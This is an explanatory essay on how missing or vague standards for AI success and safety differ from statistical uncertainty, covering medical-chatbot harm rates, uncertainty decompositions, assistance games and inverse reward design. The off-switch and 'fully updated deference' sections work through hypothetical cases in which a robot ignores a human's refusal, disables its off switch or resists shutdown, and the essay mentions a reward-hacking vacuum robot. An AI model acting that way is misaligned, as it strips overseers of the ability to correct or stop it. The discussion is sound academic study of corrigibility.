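# Missing and underdetermined standards for AI success and safety, and why they differ from statistical uncertainty

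## What it means for a standard to be missing rather than uncertain

A standard for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the criterion people use to judge whether its behaviour is successful or safe. Developers test against standards before release, buyers write them into contracts, and regulators enforce them. Often a standard exists, but someone is uncertain what it is or how often the system meets it. In other cases the standard is missing, because nobody has settled one, or underdetermined, because everything people have said, written and agreed still allows two or more verdicts. People ordinarily reduce uncertainty by collecting data, but engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether data, or probability theory in general, can help when nobody has fixed the standard.

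There are four main views in this disagreement. The first is that the right standard already exists and a system can learn it. The second is that the people a system affects have to set the standard. The third, from the philosophy of value, is that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. The fourth, from the philosophy of language, is that several precise standards can be acceptable at once.

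Suppose a medical chatbot is allowed to give harmful answers at most 5% of the time, and reviewers read 1,000 of its answers. If "harmful" means dangerous to the patient, 20 answers fail, a rate of 2.0%. If it means any departure from clinical guidelines, 90 fail, a rate of 9.0%. The 95% interval, the usual measure of sampling error, is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of answers. The margin is about 0.9 percentage points for the first rate and 1.8 for the second. Neither interval includes 5%, so the chatbot passes under the first definition and fails under the second.

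Reading more answers would not resolve the conflict between the two verdicts. If the reviewers read 100,000 answers, a hundred times as many, and found the same rates, the intervals would shrink tenfold, to about 0.09 and 0.18 points. The reviewers would then be more certain of both conflicting verdicts.

These numbers are invented, but *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in real data. Physicians rated four chatbots' answers, nearly all from late 2024, to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, gave problematic answers to 21.6% of the questions and unsafe answers to 5%, so it would meet a 10%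 limit on unsafe answers but not on problematic ones. The choice of definition also affects comparisons between chatbots. GPT-4o and Llama tied at 13% unsafe, but Llama gave more problematic answers (43.2% against 31.5%, a difference just short of statistical significance). The models are long out of date, so the rates are little guide to today's chatbots, but whether a chatbot meets a limit still depends on the definition used.

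Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger medical benchmark, with results that now cover models from 2026, and had to make similar choices. They counted an error as severe only if three physicians all rated it so, and they left out financial harm. They also counted a failure to recommend something useful as a harm. Such omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and someone who thinks that "do no harm" covers only what a chatbot tells people to do would exclude them all. Wu and colleagues defend their choices and acknowledge that harm ratings are subjective. Their physicians agreed closely. On actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, three ratings fell within a three-point range of a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. But agreement in using one scale is little evidence about whether another scale would have been just as reasonable.

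### What data can reduce

Engineers build a system to a specification that defines its task, environment, objective and limits, then check the system against it. A standard of success or safety should be part of that specification. Once the specification defines failure, the failure rate has a definite value, and not knowing that value is statistical uncertainty.

A test report has to specify which quantity it estimates. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population.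 Both intervals are valid, but someone has to choose which quantity to estimate.

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise that remains however good the model is, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more information could supply. The names come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). For the chatbot, doubt about whether the next answer will be dangerous is usually classed as aleatoric. Doubt about whether the long-run rate is really 2.0% is epistemic, and only this doubt shrinks as reviewers read more.

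A common formula splits the total in two:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

Here y is the outcome, θ is the model of the world that might be true, H (entropy) measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and I (mutual information) measures how much learning θ would reveal about y. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. A fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, nobody knows which, both get a forecast of 50% heads, which is one bit of uncertainty. That bit is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the trick coin, where a single toss removes it.

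The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought about these terms and use a case like the trick coin to show that they conflict. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the candidate models disagree call it maximal, since the two candidates predict opposite results, while those who measure it by how many candidates remain call it close to zero, since only two are left. Even a fair coin is predictable to somebody who knows the exact physics of the toss, so whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns that physicists divide uncertainties by source into statistical and systematic, which does not correspond to the division into aleatoric and epistemic.

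For the chatbot these quarrels matter less than something all the schools take for granted, which is y. In the formula y is an outcome that somebody has already defined. In the chatbot's case y is "this answer is harmful", and the reviewers cannot record a value for the borderline answers until somebody tells them which meaning to use. (One can try to treat the meaning itself as a further unknown and give it a probability. What such a probability would measure is a hard question of its own.)

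A standard is not necessarily missing just because unlimited data would leave it uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that a system can face one bit of uncertainty that no amount of data from its deployment would reduce, but that a single observation of a different kind would remove. The 5% limit may be like that, since asking the regulator might reveal what they meant by "harmful", while collecting another 100,000 answers would not.

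### Normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy

On the phone, the regulator may reply that the drafters wrote "dangerous" in their notes, in which case a standard existed but the reviewers didn't know it. Or the regulator may reply that nobody ever discussed the point.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, have a term for each situation. They define normative uncertainty as "the unknown features of an environment that the agent must learn" so as to behave optimally. The word "optimally" carries a lot here, because behaviour can be optimal only by some measure, so the definition assumes that a measure exists. They define normative indeterminacy as "the lack of prior standards or forms of consensus" for the setting in which a system works, which leaves its specification problematic or incomplete. (They go on to argue that the people affected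 have to supply what is lacking.)

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) had not yet drawn this distinction in their 2019 paper, subtitled *Addressing Normative Uncertainty through Sociotechnical Commitments*, and used "normative uncertainty" for both situations. Ethicists also use the phrase for doubt about which moral theory or which norms are right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats that doubt as the rational response to disagreement between people and between theories. In what follows, normative uncertainty means not knowing a standard that one assumes to exist, and normative indeterminacy means that no settled standard exists.

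### How a standard can fail to decide

Indeterminacy has several causes, and they call for different repairs.

- Nobody set a standard. A company gives an AI agent access to a shared drive and asks it to free up space. No one has said, or even considered, whether last year's drafts may go.
- The words are vague. A rule tells the chatbot to send patients with "severe" pain to hospital, and a patient rates the pain at six out of ten. The word behaves like "bald", the example in Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*: some people are clearly bald and some clearly are not, and our use of the word picks out no exact number of hairs in between.
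- The parts conflict. A clinic's policy forbids the chatbot to pass on what patients tell it, and also requires it to act when other people are in danger. A patient mentions driving to work despite having blackouts. Nothing in the policy ranks one clause above the other.
- The parties hold different standards. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, used Amazon's face-recognition service Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. It got false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and called the service unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommends for such a task. In their 2019 paper Dobbe and colleagues trace the quarrel to two ideas of protection, one that Amazon owes its customers under contract and one that the public expects for vulnerable people.
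- Nobody has the authority to choose. The driverless-car company Waymo regularly publishes safety reports, yet residents of Phoenix complained, as the same paper recounts, that no one had asked them whether they wanted to take part in a test.

One dispute can have several of these causes at once. The Rekognition case also involves authority, since neither Amazon nor the ACLU can bind the other. The cause matters because a sharper definition helps when a word is vague, but not when people disagree about who may define it. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) found this problem in the European Commission's proposal for an AI law. Somebody has to choose a conception of dignity or privacy before assessing a risk to it. They doubted the proposal's democratic legitimacy because it spread such choices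 over many actors.

Disagreement alone does not show that a standard is missing, because one of the parties may be wrong. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) observed in *No Right Answer?* that it is uncertain and controversial whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, yet nobody infers that there is no fact about it. A doubtful case in contract law may likewise have a right answer.

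### The full-knowledge test

To tell a missing standard from an uncertain one, it is better to ask whether full knowledge of the system, the world and people's present attitudes would settle the verdict than to look for disagreement. "Attitudes" here include what people want and intend, and what they have said, written and agreed. If full knowledge would settle the verdict, the problem is uncertainty, however hard the missing fact may be to find. Otherwise, the standard is missing or underdetermined, at least for that case. The chatbot with drafting notes in a regulator's filing cabinet is a case of uncertainty. If the regulator had never chosen a meaning and had no leaning either way, the standard would be missing or underdetermined.

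Philosophers of vagueness make nearly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes a boy who is a borderline case of "obese" only because people cannot tell by looking at him. His mother could try to settle the question with a calculation. Other borderline cases are absolute, meaning that no inquiry can settle them. For example, someone could know every fact about a two-headed man's anatomy and still be unable to say whether cutting off one head would decapitate him.

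Nobody can run the full-knowledge test, but that is acceptable because the test is meant to identify what the dispute is about. Its last item, people's present attitudes, is a more serious problem because the rival views disagree about what those attitudes contain and how much they determine.

Suppose the committee that set the 5% limit never considered departures from guidelines, but if asked today, its members would argue for an hour and then vote for the stricter meaning. They may have held the stricter standard all along, or they may have created it during that hour. Full knowledge settles the verdict if what people would conclude on reflection counts as part of what they think now, but not if the discussion created the standard. The view that the discussion created it seems stronger if a different chair or order of speakers would have changed the vote, and weaker if every fair discussion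 would have reached the same result. There are probably cases of both kinds.

Philosophers disagree about whether usage gives vague words sharp boundaries. Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we do not know. On this view, there is an exact point at which an answer becomes harmful, and a being with full knowledge would always find it, so vagueness alone could never leave a standard undecided. Dobbe and colleagues use the old puzzle about heaps to describe an opposing position, on which we could know everything about the universe and still have no argument for saying that a pile of sand becomes a heap at one particular grain. Asking what a being with full knowledge would decide cannot settle this disagreement, because each side assumes its own answer in what it means by "full knowledge".

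A consensus that will exist in ten years does not settle a verdict today, even if somebody could predict it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates deciding what an AI system should aim at from finding out what people want, and treats the movement of the target as a third problem. Views about acceptable speech, for example, have changed over the decades, and AI systems may themselves change the attitudes that people later judge them by.

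### Problems that resemble a missing standard

A missing standard is different from an incomplete model, though people often confuse the two. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and later writers speak of Knightian or ontological uncertainty when an analysis may be using the wrong variables and categories. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review whose prose a language model generated under the author's direction, points out that what a model leaves out does not widen its error bars. The review opens with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers' analysis gave too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave at launch-day temperatures outside the range they had calibrated. Everyone there knew that losing the shuttle would count as a failure, so they had a clear standard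 but a model that omitted something important. The chatbot's reviewers have the opposite problem, because they know both meanings of "harmful" but lack a standard for choosing between them.

The two problems overlap. Fauriat includes in ontological uncertainty any doubt about whether a quantity, as the analyst has defined it, is the right thing to look at, which comes close to asking what should count as harm. An overlooked possibility can also expose a gap in a standard, as when a chatbot causes a type of injury that no one had in mind when writing the rule. Noticing the possibility fixes the model, but someone still has to decide whether the injury counts.

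"Underspecification" has a technical sense in machine learning that invites a similar mix-up. Alex D'Amour and colleagues introduced it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020): a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. D’Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe how the team trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off training. On the standard test the fifty were practically equivalent. On some sets of blurred or pixelated images their scores varied by orders of magnitude more. Models for reading eye scans likewise varied more than standard tests suggested when the scans came from a new type of camera. In all of this the developers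 had a requirement in mind, accuracy on the new images, and the training procedure did not enforce it. A further test tells the good models from the bad ones, and no further test does that for two meanings of "harmful". (Kirchhof and colleagues use the same word when a user has not told a chatbot exactly what to do. A follow-up question may then uncover a wish the user already had, or prompt the user to form one.)

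A standard can also be definite but very hard to check. Großmann collects mathematical results that show this. For ordinary feed-forward neural networks, deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. For architectures powerful enough to run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every system. Each system still either has the property or lacks it. For example, a rule might say that the chatbot must never recommend the acne drug isotretinoin to a pregnant patient. Testers cannot try every question that a pregnant patient might ask, so they may never be sure that the chatbot complies, but if they find it recommending the drug, it has clearly broken the rule.

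## The view that the standard exists and can be learned

People often apply a standard they could not write down. An experienced nurse may see at once that a chatbot's answer is dangerous, yet fail to define "dangerous" in a way that classifies the next answer correctly. On the first of the four views, most specifications that look incomplete are partial descriptions of a standard that already exists in what people want, and a system can treat the rest of that standard as an unknown quantity and learn it.

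There are good reasons to hold this view, because written objectives can go wrong even when nobody doubts what people wanted. In a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Its owner knew they wanted a clean floor. A gap in a written objective is therefore only weak evidence that the standard itself is incomplete.

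The possible mistakes also differ in cost. Someone who looks for an existing standard and finds none has lost some time, and can still ask people to choose one. Someone who assumes that there is no standard and picks one may override a decision that people had already made. Since nobody can run the full-knowledge test, it is usually unclear which situation one is in, and looking first seems the better policy. (Epistemicists would add that, for vague words at least, there is always something to find.)

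### Assistance games

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes three principles for building AI systems:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle, that the machine should be uncertain about its objective, is the unusual one. Russell argues for it because "we cannot necessarily articulate those values and needs", so a machine that took a written objective as final would pursue the wrong thing. Russell expects this uncertainty to make the machine easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

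Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a mathematical form that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment. The game begins with a random draw of a reward function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, from a probability distribution that both players know. This distribution is the prior. The human sees which reward function came up and the robot does not. At every step both of them act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the human's reward. The robot revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

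P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

A reward function gains probability if it would have made the observed behaviour likely. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the robot more often ends up with a distribution over them than with a single answer.

Because both players want the same thing, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, they make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth w to the human and each staple 1 − w. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose w is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples can conclude only that w is below 0.5, so its best choice is to make 90 staples,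 worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two matter about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

Early experiments with such games allowed around ten possible reward functions or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10^400, which is closer to the variety of things a person might ask for. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. It formally defines the human player as a function that takes the reward as an input, so the game cannot represent a human who has no reward function.

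### The off-switch calculation

The best-known result about these games concerns whether a machine would let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch.

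Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

The robot does best by deferring, with an advantage of 6 over the next best option. It defers because the human's decision carries information it lacks, not because anyone programmed it to obey.

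The advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 10p, which gives these values:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

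If the human is rational, leaving the switch alone is never worse for the robot than disabling it, but once the robot is certain, it no longer has a reason to prefer leaving the switch alone.

The robot has less reason to defer if the human sometimes makes mistakes. At p = 0.6, the robot would still defer to someone who gave the wrong answer 40% of the time. At p = 0.99, an error rate of just over 2% makes acting alone the better option, and a robot that is certain will not defer to anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that refusing to defer is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

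Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine with reason to listen to people may still have reason to ignore what they say. If the robot starts at p = 0.99 and the human errs 5% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the action is good only to about 0.84 when the human says no. Acting is still worth about +5, so the robot learns from the answer but acts anyway.

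Designers cannot solve this problem by keeping the machine permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that a robot much less sure than it should be will defer but get little done. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved versions of the off-switch result for machines that learn the human's reward from preferences. They found that when the human reasons imperfectly, a machine that stays under supervision has to represent its own uncertainty about the reward, not just a single best guess. So uncertainty is necessary, at least in these models, but the numbers above show that it isn't sufficient.

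### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made this into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to learn about them, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before reaching it.

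To illustrate the argument with the off-switch numbers, suppose the robot could disable the switch, learn the action's value by studying the human, and act only if the value is +10. If the study is always accurate and does not reduce the payoff, this option is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as deferring to a perfectly rational human. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 4.6, so the robot does better by disabling the switch and studying the human.

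None of this is harmful if the machine learns the right thing, since it will then do what people want. It is harmful if the machine is heading for the wrong answer, because when the developers notice and try to turn it off, the machine treats the attempt as one more observation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine built to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine has a reason to ask about the colour, but once somebody has told it, it has no reason to let anyone turn it off.

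In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the same post, Russell replies that the paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to every reward function without paperclips. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so evidence from human behavior can raise any positive probability but can never raise zero. With a broad prior, Russell argues, the machine should never become certain of something false. He adds that the prior doesn't have to be perfect. If it leaves out the true reward function but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Russell also rejects the complaint that learning preferences only replaces the problem of writing the right objective with the problem of writing the right learning rule. He considers this real progress, just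 as writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing a square root.

Yudkowsky agrees that a learning rule is progress towards a machine that does the right thing, but says it does not bring us closer to one that people can correct. The machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which may be well before it is certain. It then maximises the average over the remaining possibilities, and Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from human values under any rule that people now know how to state.

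Astral Codex Ten does not take a side, and says the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing would correct. That seems right. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring if the 0.1% measures lost value, as he intends, but designers cannot work out that number from a prior. The vacuum robot's reward also looked nearly right. So the off-switch result gives some protection while a machine is still learning, but once it has finished, people depend on the prior having been good enough.

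### The written reward as evidence

Even a faulty written objective is some evidence of what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has the machine infer a distribution over the intended reward from the written one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out the key assumption: designers tend to choose a written reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in other environments.

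Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The designer gives it one point per gigabyte freed and tests it on a drive that holds only duplicates and temporary files. The agent does well there, but later finds a folder of last year's drafts. The designer could have written the same reward whether they thought old drafts were worthless or precious, because the agent would have behaved equally well on the test drive in either case. The written reward therefore doesn't change the probability of either possibility. An agent that took the written reward literally would delete the drafts, whereas one that plans cautiously when its estimates of the intended reward vary this much will leave them alone.

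This is the most practical form of the view, and the caution makes sense whether or not anyone had an opinion about drafts. But *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly", and nobody in this company had considered the question. If the agent asks and the designer says "keep them", the method treats the answer as information about an existing true reward, though the designer may have decided only when asked. The difference hardly matters for one agent and one folder, but it would matter more if a second designer would have said "delete them".

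### Preferences that nobody has yet worked out

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define when an AI agent's results are catastrophic rather than merely poor. They compare the results with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Both values depend on the true reward function, which they treat as random to describe the designer's state before answering.

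They divide the designer's uncertainty into two kinds. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of facts. Specification uncertainty remains when the designer has all the facts but has not yet spent the time and effort to write the specification. Uncertainty about how the world works can be of both kinds, but they treat uncertainty about the true reward as entirely specification uncertainty because they assume that, given enough time, "the human can, in principle, specify their own preferences".

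Marklund and colleagues also ask whose uncertainty the prior should express. Earlier work often used the agent's, but they use the designer's, because a prior built into the agent is part of what is being evaluated. This is a useful correction, since a paperclip machine would do very well if judged by its own prior.

Specification uncertainty resembles not knowing the product of two large numbers before multiplying them. The answer already exists, and everyone who calculates it correctly will agree. Some questions about preferences are probably like that. The committee that set the 5% limit had specification uncertainty if every fair discussion would have led it to the same meaning of "harmful". Otherwise, the assumption that the standard already existed fails.

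This assumption may not matter much for the paper's purpose, because losing everything that people have built over history is a catastrophe on almost any way of completing their preferences. It matters far more for borderline cases of harm, where the verdict depends on how those preferences are completed.

### Splitting uncertainty into three parts

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single questions put to a language model. If someone asks "Who won the race?" without saying which race, part of the model's uncertainty about the answer comes from the question, and a follow-up question could remove that part. The usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not separate this part from the rest.

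In the derivation, let z be what the user means, and let p_z be the true probabilities of the possible answers given z. Let p be the true probabilities given only the question as typed, which are the average of p_z over the user's possible meanings. Let q be the model's forecast.

The first step is to score the forecast. If the answer turns out to be y, the loss is −log q(y), which is small when the model gave y a high probability. The average loss is then

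average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is entropy, the unpredictability that even a perfect forecaster would face. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from forecasting q when the true probabilities are p, and it is zero only if q equals p.

The second step splits H(p). Imagine a perfect forecaster who sees only the typed question and forecasts p. Their average loss is H(p). If someone told them the meaning, they would forecast p_z instead, and their average loss would fall to E[H(p_z)], where E stands for the average over meanings. The difference is the average of KL(p_z‖p), the extra loss from using p when p_z is correct. So

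H(p) = E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z‖p)]

The third step puts this into the first equation:

average loss = E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z‖p)] + KL(p‖q)

The first term is residual aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the meaning is known. The second is specification uncertainty, the amount that a clarification would be expected to remove. The third is epistemic uncertainty, which a better model would remove. (Vashurin and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of losses, of which this is the most familiar.)

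Suppose someone asks whether it will rain tomorrow in Springfield, and is equally likely to mean either of two towns. The chance of rain is 90% in one and 10% in the other, so given only the question it is 50%. The model's forecast is 70%, which gives it an average loss of 1.13 bits. Of these, 0.47 come from the ordinary unpredictability of the weather, 0.53 from not knowing which town is meant, and 0.13 from the model's bad forecast. Asking "which Springfield?" would therefore reduce the loss more than improving the model would.

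Vashurin and colleagues tested whether the measure could pick out underspecified questions. One dataset, CoQAR-U, has 1,000 questions about short passages, each given once with the full passage and once with a version from which the researchers had cut the key information. The other, AmbigQA, has 1,971 general questions, 1,141 of which have more than one interpretation. A separate language model wrote five possible clarifications for each input, and the researchers measured how much the answers changed from one clarification to the next.

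They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen underspecified question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well-specified one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With the smaller of two Gemma models, the specification term scored about 0.78 on CoQAR-U and 0.66 on AmbigQA.

The first of these is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary aleatoric uncertainty, computed without any clarifications, already scored 0.74 on CoQAR-U. On AmbigQA the ordinary measures scored between 0.50 and 0.54, so the new term picked up ambiguity that they had missed. But a score of 0.66 means it still ranks an unambiguous question above an ambiguous one about a third of the time.

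The construction assumes a true intent, which Vashurin and colleagues write as z* and say is never observed. In CoQAR-U there was certainly something to recover, because the researchers had removed it themselves. In AmbigQA a question counts as underspecified if it has several interpretations, regardless of what the asker meant. A high score therefore shows that different readings lead to different answers, but not that the user meant one of those readings.

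The same holds if z ranges over the meanings of "harmful". If a chatbot's answer departs from clinical guidelines but endangers nobody, and each of the two meanings has a probability of one half, the verdict on the answer carries one bit of uncertainty. Under the formula, all of it counts as specification uncertainty, whether the regulator has drafting notes on the meaning or never considered the matter.

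### What the view needs

Learning a standard requires a prior that includes it. If the reviewers' system considers only "dangerous" and "departs from guidelines", and the regulator meant "would lead a patient to stop treatment", no amount of evidence will lead the system to the regulator's meaning. Language models can propose more candidate meanings, as in the experiments by Vashurin and colleagues, but as they acknowledge, the estimates then depend on which meanings the proposing model treats as plausible. Neth doubts that the approach saves designers much work here, since the right prior over preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. That may be too pessimistic, because designers specifying a prior only have to give the truth some probability, not identify it in advance. But the robot that ignored a "no" gave the truth a probability of 1%, and would have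 needed more than one answer to find it.

The view also assumes there is a fact for the system to learn, and the off-switch game shows why this matters. Deferring was worth 6 because the human's decision depended on whether the action was good. If the human instead has no view and allows the action with probability q whatever its value, deferring is worth −2q, which is never better than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of off switch to a lightning strike. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that uncertainty about a utility function has to be resolvable by some conceivable observation. Otherwise the machine behaves as if it had one fixed utility function. In this example, it would value the action at −2 and not take it.

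People might still want the machine to obey someone who makes up their mind only when asked, because the decision is that person's to make. That would be a good reason, but the game does not include it, since the robot in the game defers to people only as sources of information.

When a robot serves several people, it is even less clear what fact it would be learning. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves many humans with different rewards. They point out that known impossibility theorems about voting apply, and that people may misrepresent what they want to influence the robot in their favour. In the game they analyse most closely, the robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. It can learn each person's reward from that person's behaviour, but it does not learn to add the rewards together, because the designers chose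 that rule.

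## The view that the people affected must set the standard

A robot cannot learn from people's behaviour how to combine their wishes, so somebody has to choose how. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues argue that people must also choose much of what "safe" means, and that this choice belongs to everyone a system affects, not just its developers.

### Why past behaviour may not contain the answer

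The argument starts from systems engineering, where safety is an emergent property. It arises from how the parts of a system interact, including operators, procedures and institutions as well as machines. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with mild chest pain to wait an hour. That may be harmless at a clinic where a nurse reads every exchange within minutes, and dangerous at one where nobody does. Nobody can tell which by inspecting the chatbot alone. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot simply learn safety norms by observation, and that people have to create those norms by seeing how the system works among them and saying what they will accept.

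Emergence is a good reason to test the chatbot in the clinic, but it is not evidence that the clinic lacks a standard. A road's accident rate also emerges from drivers, weather and the road surface together, yet it has a definite value once somebody has defined an accident. The safety engineers whom Dobbe and colleagues quote describe safety as enforcing constraints on a system, which presupposes that somebody has already set them.

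Gilbert (2021) makes a stronger argument in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, which is that a new technology often changes the activity whose norms it was meant to follow. The idea of a jaywalker, for example, arose only after cars had changed how roads worked. Earlier records of how people crossed the street could not have shown whether jaywalking should be an offence, because nobody had yet faced the question. Gilbert expects self-driving cars to change roads again, and rejects the assumption that there is "an underlying definition of the good" that engineers only have to encode. Gilbert adds that even if one existed, nobody could discover or measure it without reordering human life to fit it.

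On this argument, past behaviour is evidence about a practice that the system will replace. That matters a lot for a fleet of cars that rearranges a city, but much less for a chatbot that repeats advice nurses already give by phone, since the nurses have standards for that advice.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues trace missing standards to vagueness. They sort existing work on AI safety by three philosophical accounts of vagueness and link each account to the kind of feedback its followers prefer.

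An epistemicist thinks that people who draw a boundary in different places are either ignorant of the true one or talking about different things. Dobbe and colleagues find the same attitude in the belief that, of any two ethical options, one must be better or they must be equal, even if nobody knows which. On this view, the natural response is to gather more information, an approach they connect with preference learning, including Russell's programme of inferring what people want from what they do. They object that behaviour can be a poor source of information, because sometimes there is too little of it and sometimes observing it would be wrong. A clinic could learn a lot about what its patients regard as harm by tracking what they did after each chat, but the patients might reasonably object.

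Ontic incomparabilism, the opposing position on heaps, holds that nothing in the world favours one boundary over another. In ethics it is associated with value pluralism, which denies that any single scheme could rank all human values. Dobbe and colleagues connect ontic incomparabilism with refusal, the rejection of a system as unsuitable. Some critics of face recognition, for example, compare it to plutonium and want hardly anyone to use it. Refusal can stop a bad system, but Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society.

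On the third account, semantic indeterminism, a word has a definite meaning only as far as a community agrees on one. Persians and Romans could draw different lines for "heap" without disagreeing about any fact. Dobbe and colleagues connect this account with research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many definitions of bias and tools for making outcomes more equitable between groups. They object that this approach only postpones the problem, because the designer or the people affected still have to choose a definition.

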